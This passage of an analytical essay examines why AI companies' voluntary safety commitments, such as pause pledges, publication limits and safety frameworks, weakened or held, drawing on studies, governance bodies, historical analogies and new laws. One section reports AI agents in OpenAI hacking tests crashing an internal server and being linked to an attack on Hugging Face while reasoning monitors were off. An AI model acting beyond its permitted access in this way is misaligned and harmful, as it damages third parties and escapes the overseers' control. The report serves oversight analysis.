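Vague or private wording ranks third. It affects how a commitment ends but gives nobody a motive to abandon it. Anthropic had to announce the end of its written promise to pause, but it could drop its private assurance about the frontier without telling anyone. Vagueness does no harm unless somebody has a reason to exploit it. MIRI's rule covered only "most" results, and OpenAI set no stopping test for GPT-2, yet neither commitment eroded.

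Changes of leadership and belief are another possible cause, but the staff departures at OpenAI were more likely a result of the weakened commitments than a cause. A former employee told Nolan's magazine that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. OpenAI had started selling access to its models four years earlier and had stopped describing its best ones in 2023. At Anthropic, two commitments eroded even though the company has had the same chief executive since its founding.

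Some leaders did change their beliefs. Leahy came to think that developers should respect one another's safety concerns, and MIRI's leaders lost hope in their research. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever decided that open publication had been a mistake. This belief also suited the company's finances, so it is hard to know how much it influenced OpenAI's publication policy by itself.

Withholding GPT-2 lost its value because others replicated the model, and EleutherAI used this argument to justify releasing its own models. But replication did not make anyone break a promise. OpenAI completed its release schedule even though larger models were already public, and Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after two students had released a better one.

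The failure of the research explains only MIRI's case. MIRI did less secret work as a result, but it is not known to have dropped the rule.

Researchers' wish to publish and be judged by their peers ranks last among the causes. It should have led the large companies to publish more about their methods, but they now publish less than they used to. Evan Hubinger did get an exemption from MIRI's rule, but Google DeepMind kept its stricter review while researchers were leaving, and Brundage resigned from OpenAI without getting its limits on publishing lifted.

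### Time inconsistency

A promise is time-inconsistent if making it is the best choice today and breaking it will be the best choice later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in 1977. One of their examples was a government that says it will never protect houses on a flood plain, hoping that nobody will build there. Once people have built, the government will want to protect them.

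Suppose a young AI company is considering a promise to pause if its models become dangerous. If people believe the promise, it will bring in recruits and supporters worth $300 million. There is a 20% chance that the company will later have to pause, which would cost $1 billion. Breaking the promise would cost $400 million in lost trust.

| Choice | Expected value at the start | Value from the moment a pause is due |
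|---|---|---|
| Make no promise | $0 | $0 |
| Promise and keep it | $300m − 0.2 × $1,000m = $100m | −$1,000m |
| Promise and break it | $300m − 0.2 × $400m = $220m | −$400m |

At the start, a promise the company means to keep is worth $100 million more than no promise. By the time the pause is due, the company has already received the $300 million, so breaking the promise saves it $600 million. If recruits and supporters foresee this, they won't believe the promise, and the company loses the $100 million that a binding promise would have earned. A company that made the promise dishonestly would expect to gain even more if people believed it, so outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of honest companies.

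The example leaves out the harm to the public. A company that cared about that harm would have a further reason to keep its promise, since breaking it might cause a catastrophe. But if a rival's release convinced the company that a careless competitor would cause the same catastrophe anyway, it might no longer see that risk as a reason to keep even a sincere promise.

The theory closely fits Anthropic's promise to pause. A company gets the benefits of such a promise early, but a pause would cost it more as it grows. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $14 billion in the month it withdrew the promise. The theory also fits OpenAI's early promise about secrecy, which helped the new laboratory recruit researchers but later hindered its business. It does not fit MIRI, for which keeping secrets never became a greater burden.

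Some support comes from companies outside this history. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety rules of 12 companies. A company outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. One explanation the paper offers is that a company with weaker models is less likely to have to act on its promises, so ambitious promises are easier to make.

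### Decoupling

Sociologists use "decoupling" to mean a gap between the formal rules an organization displays and the work its members do. John Meyer and Brian Rowan describe organizations that adopt rules because outsiders expect them, then carry on largely as before.

Decoupling explains commitments that lapse without announcement better than time inconsistency does, because time inconsistency involves a decision to break the commitment and decoupling may not. OpenAI, for example, still displays its Charter while telling policymakers that a different set of principles guides its work.

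OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers is another example, though it concerns resources rather than publication. The company had promised 20% of its computing power to the team studying the long-term risks of AI. Nolan recounted that about half a dozen people familiar with the team said it never received this. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that this triggered no accountability mechanism.

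When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it rewrote its policy to match what it was willing to do, which is almost the opposite of decoupling. MIRI's rule was not decoupled from practice either, since one of its teams was still following strict secrecy rules in 2023, even though some members thought the rules slowed them down.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) looked for signs of decoupling in AI companies' published safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's RSP, by tracing individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions came with an explanation, and for these Zhu checked whether a reader of the explanation alone would learn about each important change. Companies that want to look stricter than they are would leave out loosened commitments more often than tightened ones, but if the omissions were accidental, both kinds would be left out equally often.

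Companies did not clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Decoupling predicts this difference, but it almost disappears if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. By that standard, companies said nothing about 33% of the weakened commitments and 30% of the strengthened ones. For about 37% of the weakened commitments, they mentioned the subject but did not make clear that the rule had become looser.

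The evidence has other weaknesses. AI models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. The study also compared policies with explanations of policies, whereas decoupling is about how policies relate to conduct.

Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause in 2026, but it had already weakened part of that promise when it revised its policy in October 2024. Zhu found that the revision let the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy avoid a pause when the required safeguards were not ready, by approving faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's explanation. The main promise remained in place, since the policy still required a pause in training if security fell short.

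### How companies scored on voluntary commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024.

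The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Apple 13%, so the companies with the strongest history of concern about AI did comparatively well. Companies scored worst on protecting unreleased model weights, the commitment closest to publication restraint, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero on it.

A zero meant that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. They scored the companies only once, so the results can't show whether any company's conduct got better or worse. The study is better evidence that outsiders cannot check these commitments than that companies broke them.

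Twenty companies eventually signed a more demanding promise, introduced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves, and to publish a framework explaining how they would do this.

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 as failing to honor the commitment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks.

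However, when Stelling and colleagues compared the 12 published frameworks with standards based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify, and without such a definition nobody can show that a company has exceeded its limit.

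The most direct evidence of weakening comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June, and the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and the grades depend on the experts' judgment, but anyone can check the changes to the pledges in the companies' own documents.

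All four companies weakened their commitments, so something in their shared situation probably matters more than the character of any one company. Three of the four did so even though they have leaders who had long worried about dangerous AI.

### Learning or rationalization

On a much more favorable reading of this history, the organizations learned from experience and rightly changed their minds. OpenAI took this view of its own record in 2025, when it blamed its caution over GPT-2 on its old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. It argued that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

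The argument for letting companies revise their commitments has some merit. GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. Anthropic wrote its 2023 rules for models that nobody had yet built, so it was very likely to get some of them wrong. It later found that its tests gave ambiguous results and that nobody could reliably measure its safety margin. A company that could never correct such mistakes would be stuck with bad rules, and other companies would conclude that they should never make commitments.

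Scientists have relaxed safety rules for good reasons before. After the 1975 Asilomar conference, American authorities adopted strict guidelines for recombinant DNA research, then loosened them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

Critics dispute the lesson OpenAI has drawn. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to avoid this. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Nolan that learning by release works best when a company makes small, frequent changes, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might be very different from the last. These are good objections to relying on release as a safety method, but they don't show that OpenAI's change of mind was insincere.

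Learning and rationalization can look alike, because people who rationalize also give reasons and often believe them. One way to distinguish them is to check whether a company's revisions ever go against its interest. If its first rules were as likely to be too loose as too strict, the company should later tighten about as many as it loosens. Zhu's figures for the three safety-motivated companies in the study are mostly far from that even balance. The "weakened" column includes commitments that a company removed or moved out of its framework.

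| Revision of the framework | Weakened | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Across all 12 revisions, companies weakened 75% of the existing commitments that they substantially changed. That figure excludes new commitments. Counting those as strengthening gives 230 changes that weakened a framework and 249 that strengthened one, which is much closer to what would be expected if companies were revising their frameworks based on what they had learned. But giving every change equal weight overstates the strengthening, because a new duty to publish a report does not make up for losing a duty to stop.

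A company might also start with strict rules, planning to relax them as it learned more. It would then loosen far more rules than it tightened, even if it acted in good faith. To make this credible, the company would need to say in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a rule. OpenAI came close to doing so with its worst-case tests of gpt-oss in 2025, though it had set no such test for GPT-2.

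Evidence that a danger is smaller than expected is a reason for less protection. Learning that protection is burdensome, or that rivals do without it, doesn't show that the danger is smaller. It may still be a good reason to change course, but the company should then say that it has changed its view of what is practical.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's 2025 revision weakened its commitments. One of its thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the pace from 2020 to 2024 as an example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". Zhu notes that DeepMind announced it had "sharpened" its capability levels, though removing the figure made this threshold less specific. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change and observed that, without one, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. They also acknowledged that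 the company's practice may not have changed.

MIRI is the most convincing example of learning, because its leaders admitted that their main research program had largely failed, which was embarrassing and brought them no obvious benefit. Nobody at Anthropic has explained what the company learned that ended its assurance about the frontier, so there is no explanation to assess.

Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause seems to reflect both learning and competitive pressure. The company explained its reasons at length, and its points about ambiguous tests and impossible security standards do look like things it learned. But it had already considered careless rivals in 2023, and had ruled out lowering its standards to match theirs except in an extreme emergency. In 2026 it gave rivals' progress as a main reason for dropping the promise, without claiming that such an emergency had arrived.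 Anthropic may have learned that careless competition was more likely than it had hoped, but it had promised to keep its standards in that situation.

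## Which features made commitments last

Careful drafting doesn't guarantee that a commitment will last. Anthropic's promise to pause had the most detailed triggers of any commitment in this history, but Anthropic withdrew it after 29 months. MIRI's rule had no end date or test and covered only "most" results, yet MIRI is not known to have dropped it.

Including Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, there are 14 cases, and the commitment eroded in three of them. Most design features appear in only one to three cases, and several often appear together. The cases can therefore suggest which features help, but not how much.

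### Fixed schedules

Only the staged release of GPT-2 followed a published sequence of steps, and OpenAI completed it. This is weak evidence that schedules make commitments last, particularly since OpenAI lost no sales by waiting. But there is a good theoretical reason to expect a time limit to help.

In the earlier example, a young company would lose $400 million in trust by breaking its promise to pause. If pausing costs $100 million a month, keeping the promise is cheaper than breaking it only if the pause lasts less than four months. People could therefore believe a promise to pause for three months, but not a promise to pause for as long as necessary.

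Suppose the company then triples in size. A three-month pause would now cost it $900 million, so it would gain by breaking its promise, even the shorter one, unless it would also lose more from the damage to trust. A fast-growing company needs to promise shorter pauses or increase what it would lose by breaking its word.

A scheduled delay may end while the danger remains. Schedules work best when people can use the delay for a specific task, such as repairing known software flaws.

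### Measurable triggers and public wording

Two companies have acted on written triggers. Anthropic said its staff built better safeguards because they had to meet its ASL-3 standard. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Preparedness Framework's "critical" level for hacking.

But OpenAI had not decided in advance what safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025 and was improvising its precautions for Astra. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. The trigger made OpenAI slow down, but nobody outside the company could tell what it had to do before speeding up again.

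Triggers didn't stop either company from rewriting its rules. Neither did public wording or numbered versions, though these made the changes easier to find. Anthropic openly withdrew its published promise to pause, but let its private assurance about the frontier lapse without announcing it. Although this comparison covers only two commitments by one company, it is fairly close.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

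A company can't rewrite its rules as easily if it needs an outsider's consent. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 partly to provide a check on commercial pressure. The trustees own no Anthropic shares for their own benefit. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some directors, and Anthropic designed this power to grow until it covered a majority of the board.

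A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust doesn't manage the company, so it has mostly had to influence decisions through the directors it chooses. Since April 2026 it has had some direct powers over Risk Reports, including the power to demand an outside review.

There is no public record of the trust blocking a release or opposing a change to Anthropic's rules. The board had to consult the trust before changing the Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic still dropped the promise to pause. The trustees may have objected in private, or they may have agreed with the change.

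Critics have also questioned the trust's appointments. They found no evidence that Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder who joined the board in 2025, had taken much interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Hastings has long experience running a large company, but the trust exists to appoint directors who will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict.

### OpenAI's safety committee

Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

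Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said OpenAI had not resisted. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a body other than management can hold back a model, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or why.

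The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a dispute over whether the committee was doing its job. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to an evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

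OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Not For Private Gain argued that the attack was foreseeable and that the committee might lack the staff to supervise the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time for the Foundation on supervising the company.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the earlier warning signs, so the committee may have failed to act on them or may never have had the chance. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" on the committee's power to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on giving the Foundation enough staff and resources. That seems a fair summary of the public evidence. The power to halt releases is also little help with an accident during testing, unless the committee oversees the tests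 too.

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is another weakness. In Claims Journal, Alnoor Ebrahim found it hard to see how the directors could oversee themselves. He compared OpenAI with Health Net, a California health insurer that gave up its nonprofit status in 1992. Regulators made Health Net transfer 80% of its equity to a separate foundation, which gained majority control.

These are only two bodies, and both are young. OpenAI's committee has reportedly delayed models, while the trust is not publicly known to have delayed any. Neither has publicly stopped a company from weakening its written rules.

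### Safe Superintelligence and independence from revenue

An organization with nothing to sell avoids much of the pressure that weakened other commitments. MIRI had no product, and Leahy had no company when he withheld his copy of GPT-2. Safe Superintelligence is trying to get the same independence with investors' money. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, the month after he left OpenAI.

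In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised to pursue "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. It said its business model would protect its work from "short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever was more explicit, telling Bloomberg in an interview quoted by GZERO Media that superintelligence would be the first product and that the company "will not do anything else up until then".

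Sutskever later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies in the market join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. The risk that people might misuse an early product was not the company's main reason for the pledge. The company also never pledged to go slowly; it planned to advance capabilities as fast as it could while keeping safety ahead.

Hetzner (2024) observed that the founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had not explained how they would pay their bills or earn a return for investors. So far, investors have funded the company. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists three funding rounds. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a $5 billion valuation, then $2 billion in April 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. Nvidia invested in July 2026, reportedly about $5 billion, though Dina (2026), in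 *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, noted that neither company had disclosed the amount.

Sutskever argued that having no product also saves money. His rivals raise far more, he said, but spend much of it on running models for customers, sales staff and research into product features. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised by then. Sutskever answered that rivals split this money among many projects, and that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest possible computer.

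By the time of that interview, in November 2025, Sutskever was reconsidering the pledge. When Patel asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he said, "Maybe". His reasons for changing the plan were that superintelligence might take a long time and that it would be valuable for the most powerful AI to be "out there impacting the world".

Sutskever said he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance. Even people who work on AI struggle to imagine much more powerful systems, he argued, and reading an essay about one can't have the same effect as seeing it work. He imagined a gradual release even if his company went straight to superintelligence, so the question was what to release first. This is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, which Sutskever's company had seemed to reject.

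Sutskever may well have been sincere, since the argument is reasonable and he also gave the case against it. But the change would also suit a company that eventually has to earn a return. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that some investors were pressing him to show progress towards a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said the company would launch its first model within days, but no launch followed.

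By 14 November 2026, after 29 months, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). The outcome so far is *kept*. SSI has also withheld its research papers, which it never promised to do. Its ideas are its main asset, so this secrecy probably has a commercial motive. Sutskever told Patel that "circumstances" made it hard to discuss one of his ideas about machine learning.

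MIRI, Leahy and Safe Superintelligence all kept their commitments while they had no product to sell. None of them is known to have turned down a large and certain profit, since MIRI's secret research largely failed, Leahy's model performed poorly, and outsiders can't tell whether Safe Superintelligence has anything worth selling.

Independence from revenue doesn't create restraint by itself. The volunteers at EleutherAI had no product and still chose to publish their models. That independence can also end, as it did at OpenAI, which had no product when it promised not to keep information private for private benefit but began selling access to a model a few years later.

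### Agreement among rivals

A company gives up less by waiting to publish if its rivals wait too. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, tried to develop shared norms for publishing AI research after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. It began discussions with researchers in 2019 and published six recommendations in May 2021.

Under the recommendations, researchers were to discuss the possible harms of their work and disclose more about it in their papers. Laboratory leaders were to review risks earlier in a project and praise staff who identified them. Conferences and journals were to consider harm during peer review and set up a separate process for assessing it. The recommendations included no list of results to withhold and no penalty for noncompliance.

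This work has had few visible effects. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already asked authors in 2020 to describe the broader effects of their research. It replaced that requirement with a checklist in 2021. Researchers now write about risks more often, but no leading laboratory is known to have withheld a result because of the partnership's recommendations. Conferences also have little power over a company that can announce a model on its own website.

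Physicists had a similar problem in 1939. Leo Szilard saw that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, which could make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in several countries to keep their measurements secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results that spring anyway, and American physicists then published theirs.

Secrecy worked better once a committee coordinated it. In 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Journals could still record the date a withheld paper had arrived, so its authors would eventually get credit for being first. This removed one of the main reasons to publish quickly. The war made cooperation easier, and the American government soon took over the research and imposed its own secrecy.

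The lack of new papers still revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb.

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, in response to public alarm, 39 influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it about a year later, for countries that had settled their safety rules. Few laboratories could do this work, and most depended on public money, so governments could have enforced a pause if the researchers had not.

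An attempt to withhold the H5N1 results ended sooner. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the authors and journals to leave out important details. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers were public by June.

These two famous cases are not a fair sample of scientific secrecy, but in both, agreement lasted when a few people controlled something researchers needed, either publication in a journal or public funding. The leading AI laboratories publish on their own websites and pay for their own research, so only a government could easily gain similar control over them.

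AI companies can cooperate when they have to give up little. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a joint statement by eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urging a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A limit on capabilities would require them to give up much more. Constantin reported that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have proposed that laboratories agree to put safeguards in place before each increase in AI's abilities. No such agreement exists, so none of the 14 cases involves rival AI companies jointly binding themselves to withhold something.

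### Legal force

Three laws now give published safety frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements about whether they follow the framework.

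SB 53 still allows a developer to weaken its framework, but a developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes it harder to drop a rule quietly, as Zhu found companies often do. The law lists the subjects a framework has to cover, but the developer decides how much risk to accept.

New York's RAISE Act will work in much the same way from January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban when they brought the act closer to California's law.

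The fines are small for companies of this size. In February 2026, Anthropic was bringing in revenue at a rate of $14 billion a year, so $1 million was less than 40 minutes of revenue. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more, by worrying its customers and investors.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own rules say. Most leading developers have signed a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI wrote that it was the first American company to sign it. Under the code, developers write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, with a record of what each update changes and why. They don't have to publish the whole framework.

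A developer can weaken its framework under the European rules too, but it may be breaking the act itself if the new version no longer controls the risks adequately. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $14 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $420 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale. Much will depend on how the Commission interprets "adequately", and its officials have very little experience of judging such risks.

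Legal force has one perverse effect. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European requirements. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and compared the two:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for legal compliance) |
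|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such rule |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| OpenAI's internal safety advisers | They assess thresholds and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

Anthropic also has a compliance framework for California that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can defend this arrangement by saying, probably correctly, that it would publish fewer ambitious goals if every one were legally binding. But one of OpenAI's most important rules, on stopping development, is in the document that the company can abandon more easily.

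SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and it did not prevent the change. Some critics have claimed OpenAI violated Californian law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but no penalty is known to have followed. These are the only two tests so far, and they give little indication of how the European rules will work.

The state laws may not last either. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, but also wanted a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. A federal law could be stricter or looser than the state laws it replaced.

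### Whether restraint lasted mainly where secrecy paid

A cynical explanation for all of this is that companies keep their promises when secrecy makes them money. The 14 cases can be sorted by how restraint affected income. (OpenAI's early promise limited secrecy, so for that case the table counts the cost of keeping the promise.)

| Effect on income | Commitments | Eroded |
|---|---|---|
| Made or protected money | OpenAI Charter forecast, Conjecture, Anthropic's capabilities research, Google DeepMind | 0 of 4 |
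| Little effect | MIRI, GPT-2, Leahy | 0 of 3 |
| Cost money | OpenAI's early promise, first Claude, Anthropic's frontier assurance, promise to pause, Mythos-class models, GPT-6.1 Astra | 3 of 6 |
| Unclear | Safe Superintelligence | 0 of 1 |

Secrecy has lasted in all four cases where it was profitable. But those are only four of the 11 commitments that did not erode, so profit does not explain in general why commitments lasted. Companies also kept or completed three commitments that cost them money, and three more lasted without much effect on income.

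The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that commitments eroded only where keeping them was expensive. If three of the 14 commitments had eroded at random, the chance that all three would be among the six expensive ones is about 5%, or about 10% if Safe Superintelligence's refusal to sell anything also counts as expensive. These figures make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the cases are not independent and anyone sorting them already knows how each one ended.

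The companies lost income for less than a year under the expensive commitments they kept, whereas the three expensive commitments that eroded had no end date. The only open-ended and possibly expensive commitment that has held is Safe Superintelligence's pledge, and the company's founder is no longer sure he wants to keep it.

Anthropic's delay of new models, which also has no fixed end date, will soon provide another test.
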